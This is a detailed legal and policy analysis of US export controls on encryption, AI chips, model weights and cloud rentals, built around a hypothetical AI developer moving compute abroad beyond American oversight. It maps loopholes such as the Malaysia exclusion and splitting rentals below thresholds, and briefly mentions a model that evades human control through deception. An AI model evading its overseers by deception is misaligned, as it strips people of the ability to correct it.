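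The government was already loosening the rules. In November 1996 President Clinton ordered commercial encryption moved from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list. Commerce still treated it more strictly than other software. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) excluded the transferred encryption software, including source code, from its guidance on published material. In January 2000 the department allowed companies to sell retail encryption products of any strength to most foreign buyers after a one-time review. A license exception (reproduced in the legal database Casemine) also let people export public source code if they notified the government.

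### Moving encryption work abroad

Several American companies responded to the controls by having their encryption written abroad. In January 1999 RSA Data Security, a leading encryption company, announced a subsidiary in Brisbane. It hired two Australian programmers, Eric Young and Tim Hudson, who had written a widely used free encryption library. RSA could then sell foreign customers strong encryption written in Australia.

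Network Associates, which had bought the company behind PGP, announced a similar plan in 1998. A Swiss company would build the international version from the published source code, and a Dutch subsidiary would sell it.

Volunteer projects did the same. Theo de Raadt ran OpenBSD, a free operating system, from Calgary, Canada, which did not restrict exports of freely available encryption software. Developers outside the United States wrote the system's encryption. John Gilmore, an American, founded and paid for FreeS/WAN, which encrypted internet traffic on Linux computers. Programmers in Canada wrote the code, and the project refused contributions from Americans.

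It refused them because the controls also applied to what Americans did. Under the munitions rules, helping a foreigner design encryption was a "defense service" that needed a license, even abroad. Commerce adopted a narrower rule after it took over the encryption controls. US persons needed a license to give foreign persons technical assistance intended to help them develop or manufacture, outside the United States, encryption that would have been controlled if it were of US origin. Teaching or discussing cryptography was not enough by itself to show that intent.

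This rule made relocation harder. In 1997 Sun Microsystems announced that it would sell encryption software written by Elvis+, a Russian company in which it owned a stake. The Commerce Department looked into whether Sun's engineers had helped write it, and Sun put its plans on hold. A company could pay for foreign encryption software and sell it, but its American experts could not help write it.

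That would be a serious obstacle for an AI developer's leaders, who would want to take their researchers with them. But no equivalent rule covers general-purpose AI today. BIS could model one on the encryption rule, though it might need more authority from Congress, because the 2018 Act lists the kinds of work by US persons that BIS may control.

### How far the comparison holds

Weights and encryption software are both easy to copy, and a control on either fails permanently once someone posts the file. Enforcement can also be slow, as in Zimmermann's case, where the investigation took about three years and recovered no copies.

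Exporting the weights as a printed book would not work for a large model. At two characters per parameter and 5,000 characters per page, a model with a trillion parameters would fill 400 million pages. This hardly matters now, because posting a file online counts as publication just as printing it does.

Computing power is a more important difference. PGP ran on an ordinary home computer, so the government had no hardware to control. With AI, even if the government loses control of the weights, it can still limit what people do with them by controlling the chips.

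Encryption was also easier to replace, because its mathematics was public and competent programmers anywhere could write a good product. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American companies could argue that the controls cost them sales without keeping encryption from anyone. A frontier model costs much more to reproduce, but the same argument has become stronger for AI as Chinese open-weight models have improved. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations have signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models.

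Commercial pressure against export controls may be weaker for closed weights. Encryption companies needed to ship their software to foreign customers, while developers of closed models can sell access without giving customers the weights. The history of encryption controls is therefore a better guide to what would happen to controls on open weights than to controls on closed weights.

### Whether weights are speech

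Bernstein won over the Ninth Circuit panel partly because people can read source code. Rozenshtein argues that this reasoning does not extend to weights, since even a skilled engineer cannot understand billions of numbers by reading them. People use weights to make a computer do something. He compares them to object code, which the panel expressly left out of its ruling.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that no human writes the weights either, because an automated training process produces them. It concludes that weights will almost never be anyone's expression. Even if a court disagreed, the government might win. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that the First Amendment applied to a program for unlocking DVDs. It still upheld an order against distributing the program, because the order targeted what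 the program did.

Another essay in Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that large language models are models of expressive activity and so have a clear claim to be "pure speech". If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a restriction is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. A model built from speech can still be a tool, however, which weakens the argument. But even Rozenshtein accepts that restrictions on weights could violate users' rights if they stopped people from using models at all, and that someone might publish weights as a political protest.

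A group that wanted to move its weights in secret would have a much weaker free speech claim than Bernstein or Junger, who both wanted to publish. A developer that copies a file from its servers in Oregon to its servers in Abu Dhabi is not communicating with anyone. Courts could fully protect the publication of weights and still let the government require licenses for private transfers.

Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections, even though he thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech. The protections would make the system more likely to survive in court, however judges answered that question. The Supreme Court set out the basic protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required film censors to decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and prove there that the film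 was not protected speech. The Bernstein panel objected to the encryption rules partly because they lacked such protections.

Export licensing still falls well short of that standard. The 2018 Act exempts most BIS decisions from the usual law on judicial review of government agencies, although people can still bring constitutional claims. Newer arrangements may be no better. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a "de facto AI model licensing system" that the Trump administration had not published by mid-October 2026, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

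First Amendment protections would not necessarily let a developer move its weights abroad before officials decide. A law could require the developer to keep the weights where they are while BIS decides, for up to, say, 14 days, and, if BIS refuses, until a judge has ruled. BIS would have more difficulty meeting the burden of proof, because it would have to show a court why a transfer to a friendly country was dangerous, perhaps with little evidence of what the group intended.

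## Which advanced chips need a license, for which countries and buyers

An American developer can usually copy its weights to a friendly country without a license, but it needs chips there to run them. BIS still controls advanced chips based on their destination and recipient. An American company has to apply for a license to build a large cluster in the United Arab Emirates, but not to build the same cluster in Malaysia.

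### How BIS measures a chip

Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls* describes how BIS created ECCNs 3A090 and 4A090 in October 2022. The first version of 3A090 considered both how fast a chip could calculate and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with chips that had slower connections, the A800 and H800, and went on selling to China. A year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS dropped the test of connection speed and relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP):

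TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate steps the chip can perform, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula starts with a 2 because this counts as two operations. Manufacturers normally count both in the speeds they publish, so an exporter can multiply the published speed by the bit length without doubling it.

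The H100's score of about 15,800 comes from its 16-bit speed. The chip does twice as many 8-bit operations per second, so its score at 8 bits is the same. When a chip's scores differ, BIS counts the highest. Nvidia's B300, which came out in 2025, scores about 40,000 at 16 bits and 60,000 at 4 bits, so its TPP is about 60,000. Manufacturers advertise higher speeds for "sparse" data, where the chip can skip many of the zeros, but exporters have to ignore those speeds.

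| Chip | Trillions of operations per second | Bit length | TPP (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 989 | 16 | 15,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 16 | 20,900 |
| Nvidia B300 (fastest version) | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 |

A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under 3A090.a, the strictest part of the entry. So does a data center chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimeters) of at least 5.92. Without the density test, a manufacturer could have split one powerful chip into several small ones and sold them together. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimeters, so its density is about 19. Paragraph 3A090.b covers somewhat weaker data center chips, and 3A090.c covers the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

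The threshold is low by current standards. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has a TPP of about 5,300. Any chip a frontier developer would want for a large cluster is far above the threshold.

ECCN 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain a chip meeting the limits in 3A090, so it needs no separate calculation. Some AI servers also encrypt data, which would normally put them under an entry for encryption products. BIS has added paragraphs ending in ".z" to those entries, such as 5A002.z, and applies the chip rules to the products they cover.

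### Why American law covers chips made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and other companies assemble the servers. A server that goes straight from Taiwan to Dubai never leaves the United States, because it was never there. BIS regulates the sale through a foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, § 734.9(h), which works in three steps:

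1. The chip is the direct product of certain American technology or software, such as the programs that engineers use to design chips, or it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is. TSMC's factories use machines from American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research.
2. The chip or computer meets the limits in 3A090 or 4A090.
3. It is going to a country that the rule covers. BIS extended the rule to every country in January 2025 and kept it that way in November 2026.

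The server in Taiwan is therefore subject to the EAR, and its seller needs a BIS license to send it to Dubai, just as a seller in California would. A sale from Taiwan to Norway is also subject to the EAR but normally needs no license.

This rule is easier to enforce than the one BIS wrote for weights trained abroad. A developer can copy a file without help, but it needs a supplier to get chips, and very few companies can supply 50,000 of the best ones. Those companies depend on American tools and customers. BIS can also restrict their sales by letter. In August 2022, it sent Nvidia and AMD "is informed" letters restricting sales of their best AI chips to China and Russia, more than a month before its first general rule on such chips.

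A relocated group might try to avoid Nvidia by designing its own chip and ordering it from TSMC. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security was worried about Chinese designers using front companies to do something similar. It told chip factories to presume that certain advanced chips come under 3A090.a and are meant for data centers, unless the designer is approved or other evidence shows that they are not. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. TSMC would probably need a license to ship custom chips to an AI company that had moved to the Emirates.

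A group could also use Chinese chips, but BIS warned in May 2025 that Huawei's Ascend chips had probably involved violations of US export controls and that companies using them could face penalties. A group with American staff and property would take a considerable legal risk for inferior hardware. Huawei also struggles to make enough of the chips for customers in China.

### The tiers and quotas of January 2025

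The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, would have limited chips for almost every country. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes its three tiers. The first tier covered the United States and the 18 listed allies, whose companies could have received chips in those countries under License Exception AIA. The third covered Macau and the D:5 countries, where BIS would have applied a presumption of denial to license applications. The second covered all other countries.

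Each second-tier country had a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS would presume approval of license applications until the country used up its quota, and presume denial after that. A government could have doubled its country's quota by signing an agreement with the United States.

Large data center companies could apply for an authorization that let them build beyond the quotas. A company from a second-tier country could have obtained up to about 320,000 H100s in any one country by the end of 2027. A first-tier company could have built almost anywhere outside the third tier, but it could have placed no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the first tier and no more than 7 percent in any one second-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

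Under the Low Processing Performance exception, small orders totaling up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer did not need a license or count toward the quota. The limit was set in TPP, so it would have covered fewer chips of a more powerful model, about 1,700 H100s but only about 450 B300s.

Of these rules, only the percentage limits would have directly restricted how much of its own computing power an American company could move to a friendly country. A developer with this authorization that owned chips equivalent to a million H100s could have put at most 70,000 H100s' worth in the Emirates, however secure the site was or loyal its managers seemed. It could not have moved most of its operations to a second-tier country without giving up most of its computing power.

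The November 2026 rule repealed the percentage limits along with the quotas, and it does not limit the share of an American company's computing power that can be abroad. Michael Gayed, an investment writer, regards the percentage limits as an attempt at central planning. He argues in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) that they restricted how American companies could use their own hardware and encouraged allied governments to negotiate with suppliers from other countries. That objection is reasonable if the aim is to sell American technology.

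### The rules since November 19, 2026

The November 2026 rule replaced the tiers with a shorter list of reasons for needing a license. Two depend on the destination and one on the buyer's parent company.

Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to any country in **groups D:1, D:4 or D:5**, as they did before the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS uses D:1 for national security concerns, D:4 for missile technology concerns and D:5 for arms embargoes. Laos is in D:1, the Gulf states are in D:4, and China and Russia are in D:5.

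**Companies with a parent in Macau or a D:5 country.** These companies need a license wherever they are.

BIS added **Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil** because it thinks they present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning someone might pass the chips on to China. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

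The rule on Chinese-owned companies dates from November 2023, but it was in doubt for about a year. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved some of it to another section of the regulations, as part of a new worldwide license requirement. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the worldwide requirement, some exporters wondered whether the older rule still applied. The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026) reported that the announcement had created an opening for these companies. BIS said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, that the rule had applied all along, but that genuine data center operators did not have to stop using chips they already had, at least for now. A company that installs chips while the law is unclear may therefore be able to keep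 using them.

Exporters to most other countries, including nearly all of Europe, need a license only if a rule about the buyer or the use applies, such as the new one on data centers with Chinese customers.

### The exclusion for American companies

In the five added countries, the license requirement does not apply if the chips are going to a company that is headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is. The main condition is that whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips must report the transaction. Gayed writes that these reports are monthly, under a new § 743.10, and that the first was due on December 1, 2026.

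The exclusion makes sense if the danger is smuggling. A trading company that opened in Kuala Lumpur six months ago is more likely than Microsoft to resell its servers to a Chinese buyer, and American companies have more to lose in the United States if BIS catches them. But BIS has no such reason to trust an American company whose leaders want to escape American oversight. The exclusion depends only on where the company or its parent is headquartered, and a company planning to leave would still be headquartered in the United States when it ordered the chips.

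If an American developer that had never built outside the United States received 50,000 chips in Malaysia, officials could find out from the monthly reports within weeks and ask why. They could send the supplier an "is informed" letter to stop further deliveries if they could cite a risk that the regulations let them act on. However, many of the chips would probably have left before the report arrived. BIS also collects the reports to look for diversion, so it may see nothing wrong with a shipment that did go to the American buyer.

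BIS has no comparable exclusion for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It is therefore harder for an American developer to build in the Gulf states than in Southeast Asia, even though BIS added the Southeast Asian countries because it was worried about diversion there.

The rule could still change. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, but BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. Companies in the five countries have reason to object, because their American competitors can buy chips without a license and they can't.

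### Sales to China

Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse licenses for advanced chips to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it now decides case by case on exports from the United States to users in China or Macau if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but the B300 does not. The total computing power of any one product sold to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what American customers have received. The presumption of denial remains for Chinese companies' sites in other countries, so a Chinese company now has a better chance of a license for H200s in Shanghai than in Singapore.

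### One developer in four countries

Suppose a developer with its headquarters and ultimate parent in the United States wants to put 50,000 B300s in its own data center abroad. The developer has no Chinese customers, and no other restriction on the user or the use applies. The chips' total TPP is 50,000 × 60,000, or 3 billion, about the same as that of 190,000 H100s.

| Location | Does the shipment need a license? | Who reviews it? | On what standard? |
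|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | No | Nobody | None |
| Malaysia | No, because of the exclusion for American companies | Nobody in advance, but BIS receives reports | None |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, because it is in group D:4 | BIS, with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy | Officials' judgment of the risks; the presumption of denial for D:5 does not apply |
| China | Yes, because it is in group D:5 | The same departments | Presumption of denial |

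The same license requirements apply whether the developer buys new chips or ships its own from a data center in Texas. If it ships its own, the developer is the exporter, so it would have to file the reports on Malaysia or apply for the license itself.

The developer would not need American permission to put the servers in Norway, but it and its supplier would have to check that they know of no forbidden user or use, and keep records. The exporter would also have to file an electronic record of the shipment with the US government if the servers leave from the United States, but not if they go straight from Taiwan to Norway. In Norway, the developer would need building permits, electricity and perhaps 75 megawatts of grid capacity.

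In Malaysia, the need for a license depends largely on ownership. The American developer's order needs no license, but a supplier would need one to sell the same chips to a Malaysian company for the building next door. The developer's order also no longer faces a limit on quantity. Under the quota system of January 2025, it would have been almost four times Malaysia's three-year allowance, and the developer could have placed it only with a data center authorization and within the 7 percent limit.

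The Emirates are the only friendly country of the four where officials have to approve the developer's plan in advance. BIS's presumption of denial covers D:5 countries and companies whose parent is based in one, so it would not apply to an American developer in Abu Dhabi. The decision would depend on how officials judged the site's security and the risk of diversion. It would very likely also depend on relations between the two governments, since the largest shipments to the Gulf have followed government-to-government agreements. An administration that wanted to encourage American data centers in the Gulf might approve the license quickly.

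The presumption of denial covers all B300s going to China, even to a site that an American company owns. The developer could instead apply to send 50,000 H200s, which BIS would review case by case, but it would have to meet the conditions BIS set in January 2026. China might otherwise attract a group trying to get beyond the reach of American law, but the group would have great difficulty getting American chips there lawfully.

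If the developer's owners replaced its American parent with an Emirati one before ordering, the Norwegian shipment would still not need a license, because only parents in Macau or D:5 countries trigger the worldwide requirement. But the developer might lose the exclusion in Malaysia if BIS no longer regarded the developer itself as headquartered in the United States.

### How officials decide on an application

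BIS can decide some applications alone, but a 1995 executive order lets the Departments of State, Defense and Energy review any of them. Each department has 30 days to make a recommendation after BIS refers an application to it. If they disagree, the dispute goes to an interagency committee and can go as high as the president. The process is supposed to take no more than 90 days, but time officials spend waiting for information doesn't count, and licenses for AI chips have often taken much longer.

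For a group that wants to leave quickly, the delay could matter as much as the decision. Several departments would learn of the plan, and any one of them could object. But the real decisions may be made outside the formal process. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November 2026 rule, even though neither has a regular role in reviewing licenses. A developer with allies in the White House might overcome Pentagon officials' doubts.

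### What an application reveals

A basic application names the buyer, the final recipient and any intermediaries, and gives the type of chip, the quantity, the value and the intended use. BIS estimates that filling in the form takes about half an hour. The supporting documents take longer, particularly for AI chips. An exporter that wants case-by-case review for China has to provide:

- the chips' performance, memory and peak power consumption
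- the number of the same chips it has shipped to American customers
- a description of the site's physical security
- the recipient's procedures for checking its own customers
- a list of intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, or with an ultimate parent there.

BIS has published these requirements only for China, but it can ask for similar information before it approves a license for another country. If a company applied to export 50,000 chips to Abu Dhabi, officials would learn the cluster's location, computing power, owner and approximate opening date. The government would have few other ways to learn so much about a developer's planned move before it began.

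Applicants state on the form what the chips are for, but not why the company wants them in that country. A company could truthfully answer "training and running AI models" whether it wanted to serve customers in the Gulf or escape a court in California. Reviewers look for Chinese customers, military users and weak security, so a well-run American company with none of these would look like a good applicant.

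Outsiders would probably not hear about the application. The 2018 Act generally keeps license information confidential, although congressional committees can ask for it. The developer's employees, who might be best able to explain what its leaders were really planning, might not know that anyone had applied.

### The conditions a license can carry

BIS can attach conditions to a license, and an exporter or recipient that breaks them violates the regulations. Before a shipment goes to China, an independent laboratory in the United States has to test it, although Pillsbury notes that the laboratory can test a sample instead of every chip. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale. The exporter also has to certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order.

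The conditions also require the recipient to prevent military and other prohibited users from accessing the chips remotely. If the recipient rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that neither the recipient nor its customers will transfer model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS gives permission.

BIS no longer has a separate control on weights, but the condition on weights shows that it can still control a model through a chip license. In the Emirates, BIS could require a developer to promise not to give its weights to an Emirati partner or a new parent company. The Chinese version covers only weights trained on the licensed chips, so it would not affect a model that the developer trained in Oregon and copied to Abu Dhabi. BIS could write a broader condition covering every model on the site, and could require outside audits or a minimum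 number of staff with authority to shut the cluster down.

Such conditions would work best while the developer was still waiting for hardware. Suppliers would deliver 50,000 chips over several months, and BIS can suspend or revoke a license during that time. Revoking the license after all the servers are running would not shut them down.

BIS can attach conditions only if the exporter needs a license. A developer that found the conditions in the Emirates too strict could build in Norway or Malaysia instead, where it would not have to accept any.

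## Renting computing power in another country

A group that rents chips in a foreign data center exports no hardware, so it avoids the license application that buying the chips might require. Export controls hardly affected such rentals until November 2026, when BIS restricted them, but only for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China. This section calls those companies D:5 customers.

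### Why renting was not an export

In October 2008 a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) how its rules applied to cloud computing. BIS (2009) replied that a company providing computing capacity does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to its customer, so the service is not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). For example, a customer in Beijing who rents a server in Virginia sends in data and gets results back, but the server stays where it is. If the provider also sends the customer unpublished software or manuals, sending those can be an export.

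Under the same letter, a provider is not normally the exporter when a customer exports files from rented machines. The provider also did not have to ask about customers' nationality. By the same logic, if a developer loads its weights onto rented servers in Dubai, the exporter is the developer, not the data center's owner.

*What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes two similar BIS opinions. In 2011, BIS decided that a cloud provider did not need deemed export licenses for foreign IT staff who could see customers' controlled data. In 2014, it decided that letting customers use software in the cloud was not an export if they could not download it.

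These opinions became much more important after October 2022, when BIS restricted sales of advanced chips to China. A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could still rent them. BIS admitted a year later that it was "concerned" about this, according to the National Law Review article, but did not yet restrict rentals. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites reports that China might rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which it estimates would increase China's access to advanced AI computing by about 60 percent in 2026.

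### Two earlier attempts to close the gap

In January 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal covered infrastructure as a service, meaning raw computing power on which customers run their own software. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security said the requirement would also apply to foreign companies that resell those services.

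A proposed Commerce Department rule would have required cloud providers to tell the department when they knew that a foreign customer's transaction could result in a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. The reporting requirement came from an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed the whole rule as a proposal in March 2025, and no final rule appears to have followed.

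The proposal would have done little about an American developer renting computers abroad, because the developer is not a foreign customer. If the developer's owners had set up a new company in Dubai and opened an account in its name, an American provider would have had to find out who was behind the company, but an independent Emirati provider would not.

The other attempt is the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power to regulate remote access. The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The Senate's own version, which went to the Banking Committee, differs from the House bill in ways that would matter to a group moving abroad. Neither appears to have become law.

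| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access BIS could control | Any foreign person's | That of governments, companies and people tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| Which items | Everything subject to the EAR | Items on the Commerce Control List |
| Which services | Any network connection, including cloud computing | Infrastructure as a service |
| What the commerce secretary must find | Use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy | Use of the item "has demonstrated a serious risk" |
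| Expiry | None | After 10 years |

Under the House's *Remote Access Security Act*, BIS could restrict an AI company that had reincorporated in Dubai, because the company would be a foreign person. The secretary would first have to find a serious risk. The Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) would let BIS act only when someone connected with one of the four countries was using the chips, so it would not cover the Dubai company unless the company had ties to one of them. The Senate bill has this limit even though it mentions dangers that could come from any developer, such as training a model that evades human control through deception.

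### What § 744.24 requires

The November 2026 rule added a section to the regulations, § 744.24, which controls chips according to whom the data center will serve. Exporters need a license for advanced chips and servers if they know a data center will use them to supply more than 12 million TPP of computing power to D:5 customers. BIS decides applications case by case. The license is still for moving the chips, so the rule does not completely overturn the 2009 opinion, as the law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

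A distributor normally needs no license to sell 10,000 H100s to a Norwegian company's data center in Norway. But it does need one if it knows that the data center will rent 1,000 of the chips to a company from Shanghai. The distributor can't avoid this requirement by not asking who will rent the chips, because BIS expects chip exporters and data centers to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners.

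The data center could also buy the chips for European customers and sign the Shanghai company as a customer a year later. The rule covers this change of use, so whoever makes the transfer, such as the data center's owner or operator, needs a license even if it had no part in the original export. Morrison Foerster adds that companies cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign products with little American content, so a controlled chip inside a foreign-made server is still controlled, however small its share of the server's value.

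A provider also can't stay below the limit by splitting a service among several buildings. BIS counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. A company with sites in Oslo and Stockholm that run as one cloud has to add up the computing power the two sites supply to D:5 customers.

Data centers that were already serving D:5 customers above the threshold have 90 days from November 19, 2026, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". Losing access to American suppliers could be worse than a fine for a data center that needs new chips every year or two, but it would matter less to a company that already has all the chips it wants.

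Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows each user, are exempt. BIS says they do not pose the same threat to national security. A Chinese online retailer can therefore rent a large cluster abroad to recommend products, but it could train a language model only by staying below the threshold or using a licensed data center.

The section does not seem to cover rentals of chips located in the United States, because those chips are never exported. A Chinese company could still remotely rent chips in Virginia, for example, unless another rule applied. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate such rentals as well.

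### What a customer can do below the threshold

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so 12 million TPP is about 760 H100s (95 eight-chip servers), or 200 of Nvidia's faster B300s. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 2.9 million H100-days, so 760 H100s would need about 3,800 days, or more than ten years. A D:5 customer that stays below the limit therefore can't complete a run that large in any useful time.

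Running a finished model takes far less hardware. How many copies 760 H100s could run depends on the model and the work, but three assumptions give a rough estimate:

- The model has 1 trillion parameters of 8 bits each, so the weights take up 1 terabyte.
- Each copy uses 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 1.28 terabytes in total. After the weights, that leaves 280 gigabytes.
- Each task needs 10 gigabytes of working memory, and the software that runs the model takes up some of the rest, so one copy can handle about 20 tasks at once.

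The cluster could then run 47 copies and work on about 940 tasks at the same time. At 20 tokens a second per task, it would produce about 1.6 billion tokens a day, or more than a billion words. Longer tasks would need more memory and reduce this total. Storing the weights at 4 bits each would roughly double the number of copies.

TPP measures how fast a chip calculates and does not include memory, which often limits how many copies a cluster can run. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more memory, at 141 gigabytes. Eight H200s could hold one copy of the model, so a customer could rent 752 of them, just within the same limit, and run 94 copies.

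BIS said it wanted to keep D:5 companies from using American chips for "training or running" advanced models, but the threshold is much better suited to preventing training. A customer might rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers. Training one model across all ten would be difficult, and connecting them might make them linked data centers. But separate copies of a finished model do not need to be connected, so the customer could run nearly ten times as many copies as the threshold allows at one provider, without crossing it at any of them.

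### Who can rent without meeting the rule

An American developer with an American parent is not a D:5 customer, and neither is a company with its parent in the Emirates, Singapore or Switzerland. The American developer could rent 50,000 B300s in Norway, about 250 times the threshold, and § 744.24 would not apply, whether its leaders wanted to serve European customers or avoid an American court.

Renting can also be easier than building. A developer that wanted its own cluster in the Emirates would need a license for the chips, but a data center that already has chips there has obtained any authorization it needed. A developer that rents those chips signs a contract and uploads its weights, which normally requires no license, so BIS would have no application to review.

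The data center's own license could still hinder the move. A license for a data center in Abu Dhabi might name the approved customers or require BIS's consent for new ones. If so, BIS would learn of the developer's plan before the move. A data center in Norway would normally have no such license.

Ownership could become a problem if the group raised money abroad. A Chinese investor with a small stake would not make the group a D:5 customer, though the data center might ask for more information. If a Chinese company bought the whole group, the group would become a D:5 customer and would have to cut its rented computing power in any one data center to 12 million TPP or rely on the provider to get a license. The group could also create a problem for its provider by renting spare chips to a Chinese company, because the rule covers indirect access.

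### What a foreign provider still has to check

A data center in Oslo or Kuala Lumpur would have to find out where an American tenant and its ultimate parent are headquartered, who owns them, and whether they will pass computing power on to someone else. It would also have to follow the conditions of any license for its chips.

Providers also have reason to avoid companies on the Entity List. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Malaysia advised its data centers not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies blacklisted by the United States. One was Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. If BIS listed the foreign company that a relocated group had set up, the group might lose its rented chips in the same way. A data center that depends on American suppliers would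 take a risk by keeping such a customer, even though computing services are not exports in themselves.

American cloud companies have further duties wherever their servers are. Under the 2009 opinion, providing computing power can count as restricted support if the provider knows the computing power will directly assist certain missile work, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. Treasury sanctions may also require these companies to get a license before serving some customers.

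These duties generally don't require a provider to inspect the software its customers run. The company that wrote to BIS in 2008 said it could not see what its customers were running. A provider would notice a request for 50,000 chips, but it might not know whether the customer was running a new frontier model or whether the customer's board had approved the move.

### Objections from both sides

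Morrison Foerster advises the industry to consider sending BIS comments on the threshold and how it combines linked data centers. The firm also calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals to D:5 customers "contestable". The data center operators had reason to think those rentals were lawful, since BIS had said since 2009 that computing capacity was not subject to its rules.

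Others objected that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. Lawyers had also raised a commercial objection long before the rule. The National Law Review article warned in 2025 that data centers in Southeast Asia want Chinese customers and might buy Huawei chips if American ones came with too many restrictions.

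Supporters of stricter controls want Congress to act. Before the November rule, the advocacy group FDD Action argued that restricting chip shipments was not enough. Its *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) calls for a law that clearly covers cloud services, and for cloud providers to check who their customers are. Such checks would be more useful against a private group if, unlike the 2024 proposal, they covered domestic customers and large rentals by American companies abroad.

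IAPS wants the Senate to broaden its bill to cover managed platforms, where the provider runs the servers and the customer trains or operates a model on them. Otherwise a Chinese company could avoid the restriction by using one of these platforms. IAPS also warns that too broad a law would give the executive branch sweeping power over ordinary software. The House bill appears to cover finished software that people use online, so it could let BIS control foreigners' access to AI models as well as chips. It could also settle by statute what the June 2026 order against Anthropic left unclear.

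## Moving the company's headquarters or building abroad

An American developer could put a new holding company in Abu Dhabi at the top of its group without exporting anything, but the change could affect which chips it can buy afterwards. It could instead keep its American parent company and move only its computing power. Since July 2026, eight American companies have been able to do that in the United Arab Emirates without chip licenses.

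### The ultimate-parent test

If a firm in Shanghai owns a firm in Singapore that owns a firm in Dublin, the Dublin firm's ultimate parent is in Shanghai. Under the rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security clarified in May 2026, exporters therefore need a license to sell advanced chips to the Dublin firm.

BIS also uses this test to decide who qualifies for some exemptions. A company meets the test if either its own headquarters or its ultimate parent's is in the place the rule names, whether that is China for the restriction or the United States for the exemption.

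Suppose the owners of a developer in San Francisco are choosing where to put the group's top company. The developer has subsidiaries in Norway and Malaysia, each with its own local headquarters, and no other restriction applies.

| Headquarters of the ultimate parent | Chips for the Norwegian subsidiary | Chips for the Malaysian subsidiary | Renting 1,000 H100s from a Norwegian data center |
|---|---|---|---|
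| United States | No license | No license, but the exporter reports the sale | No license |
| United Arab Emirates | No license | License | No license |
| China | License | License | The chips' supplier or the data center needs a license |

With an Emirati parent, the Malaysian subsidiary no longer has a qualifying link to the United States, so it loses the exclusion for American companies. The group might avoid this by having the San Francisco company take delivery itself, as long as that company really kept its headquarters there.

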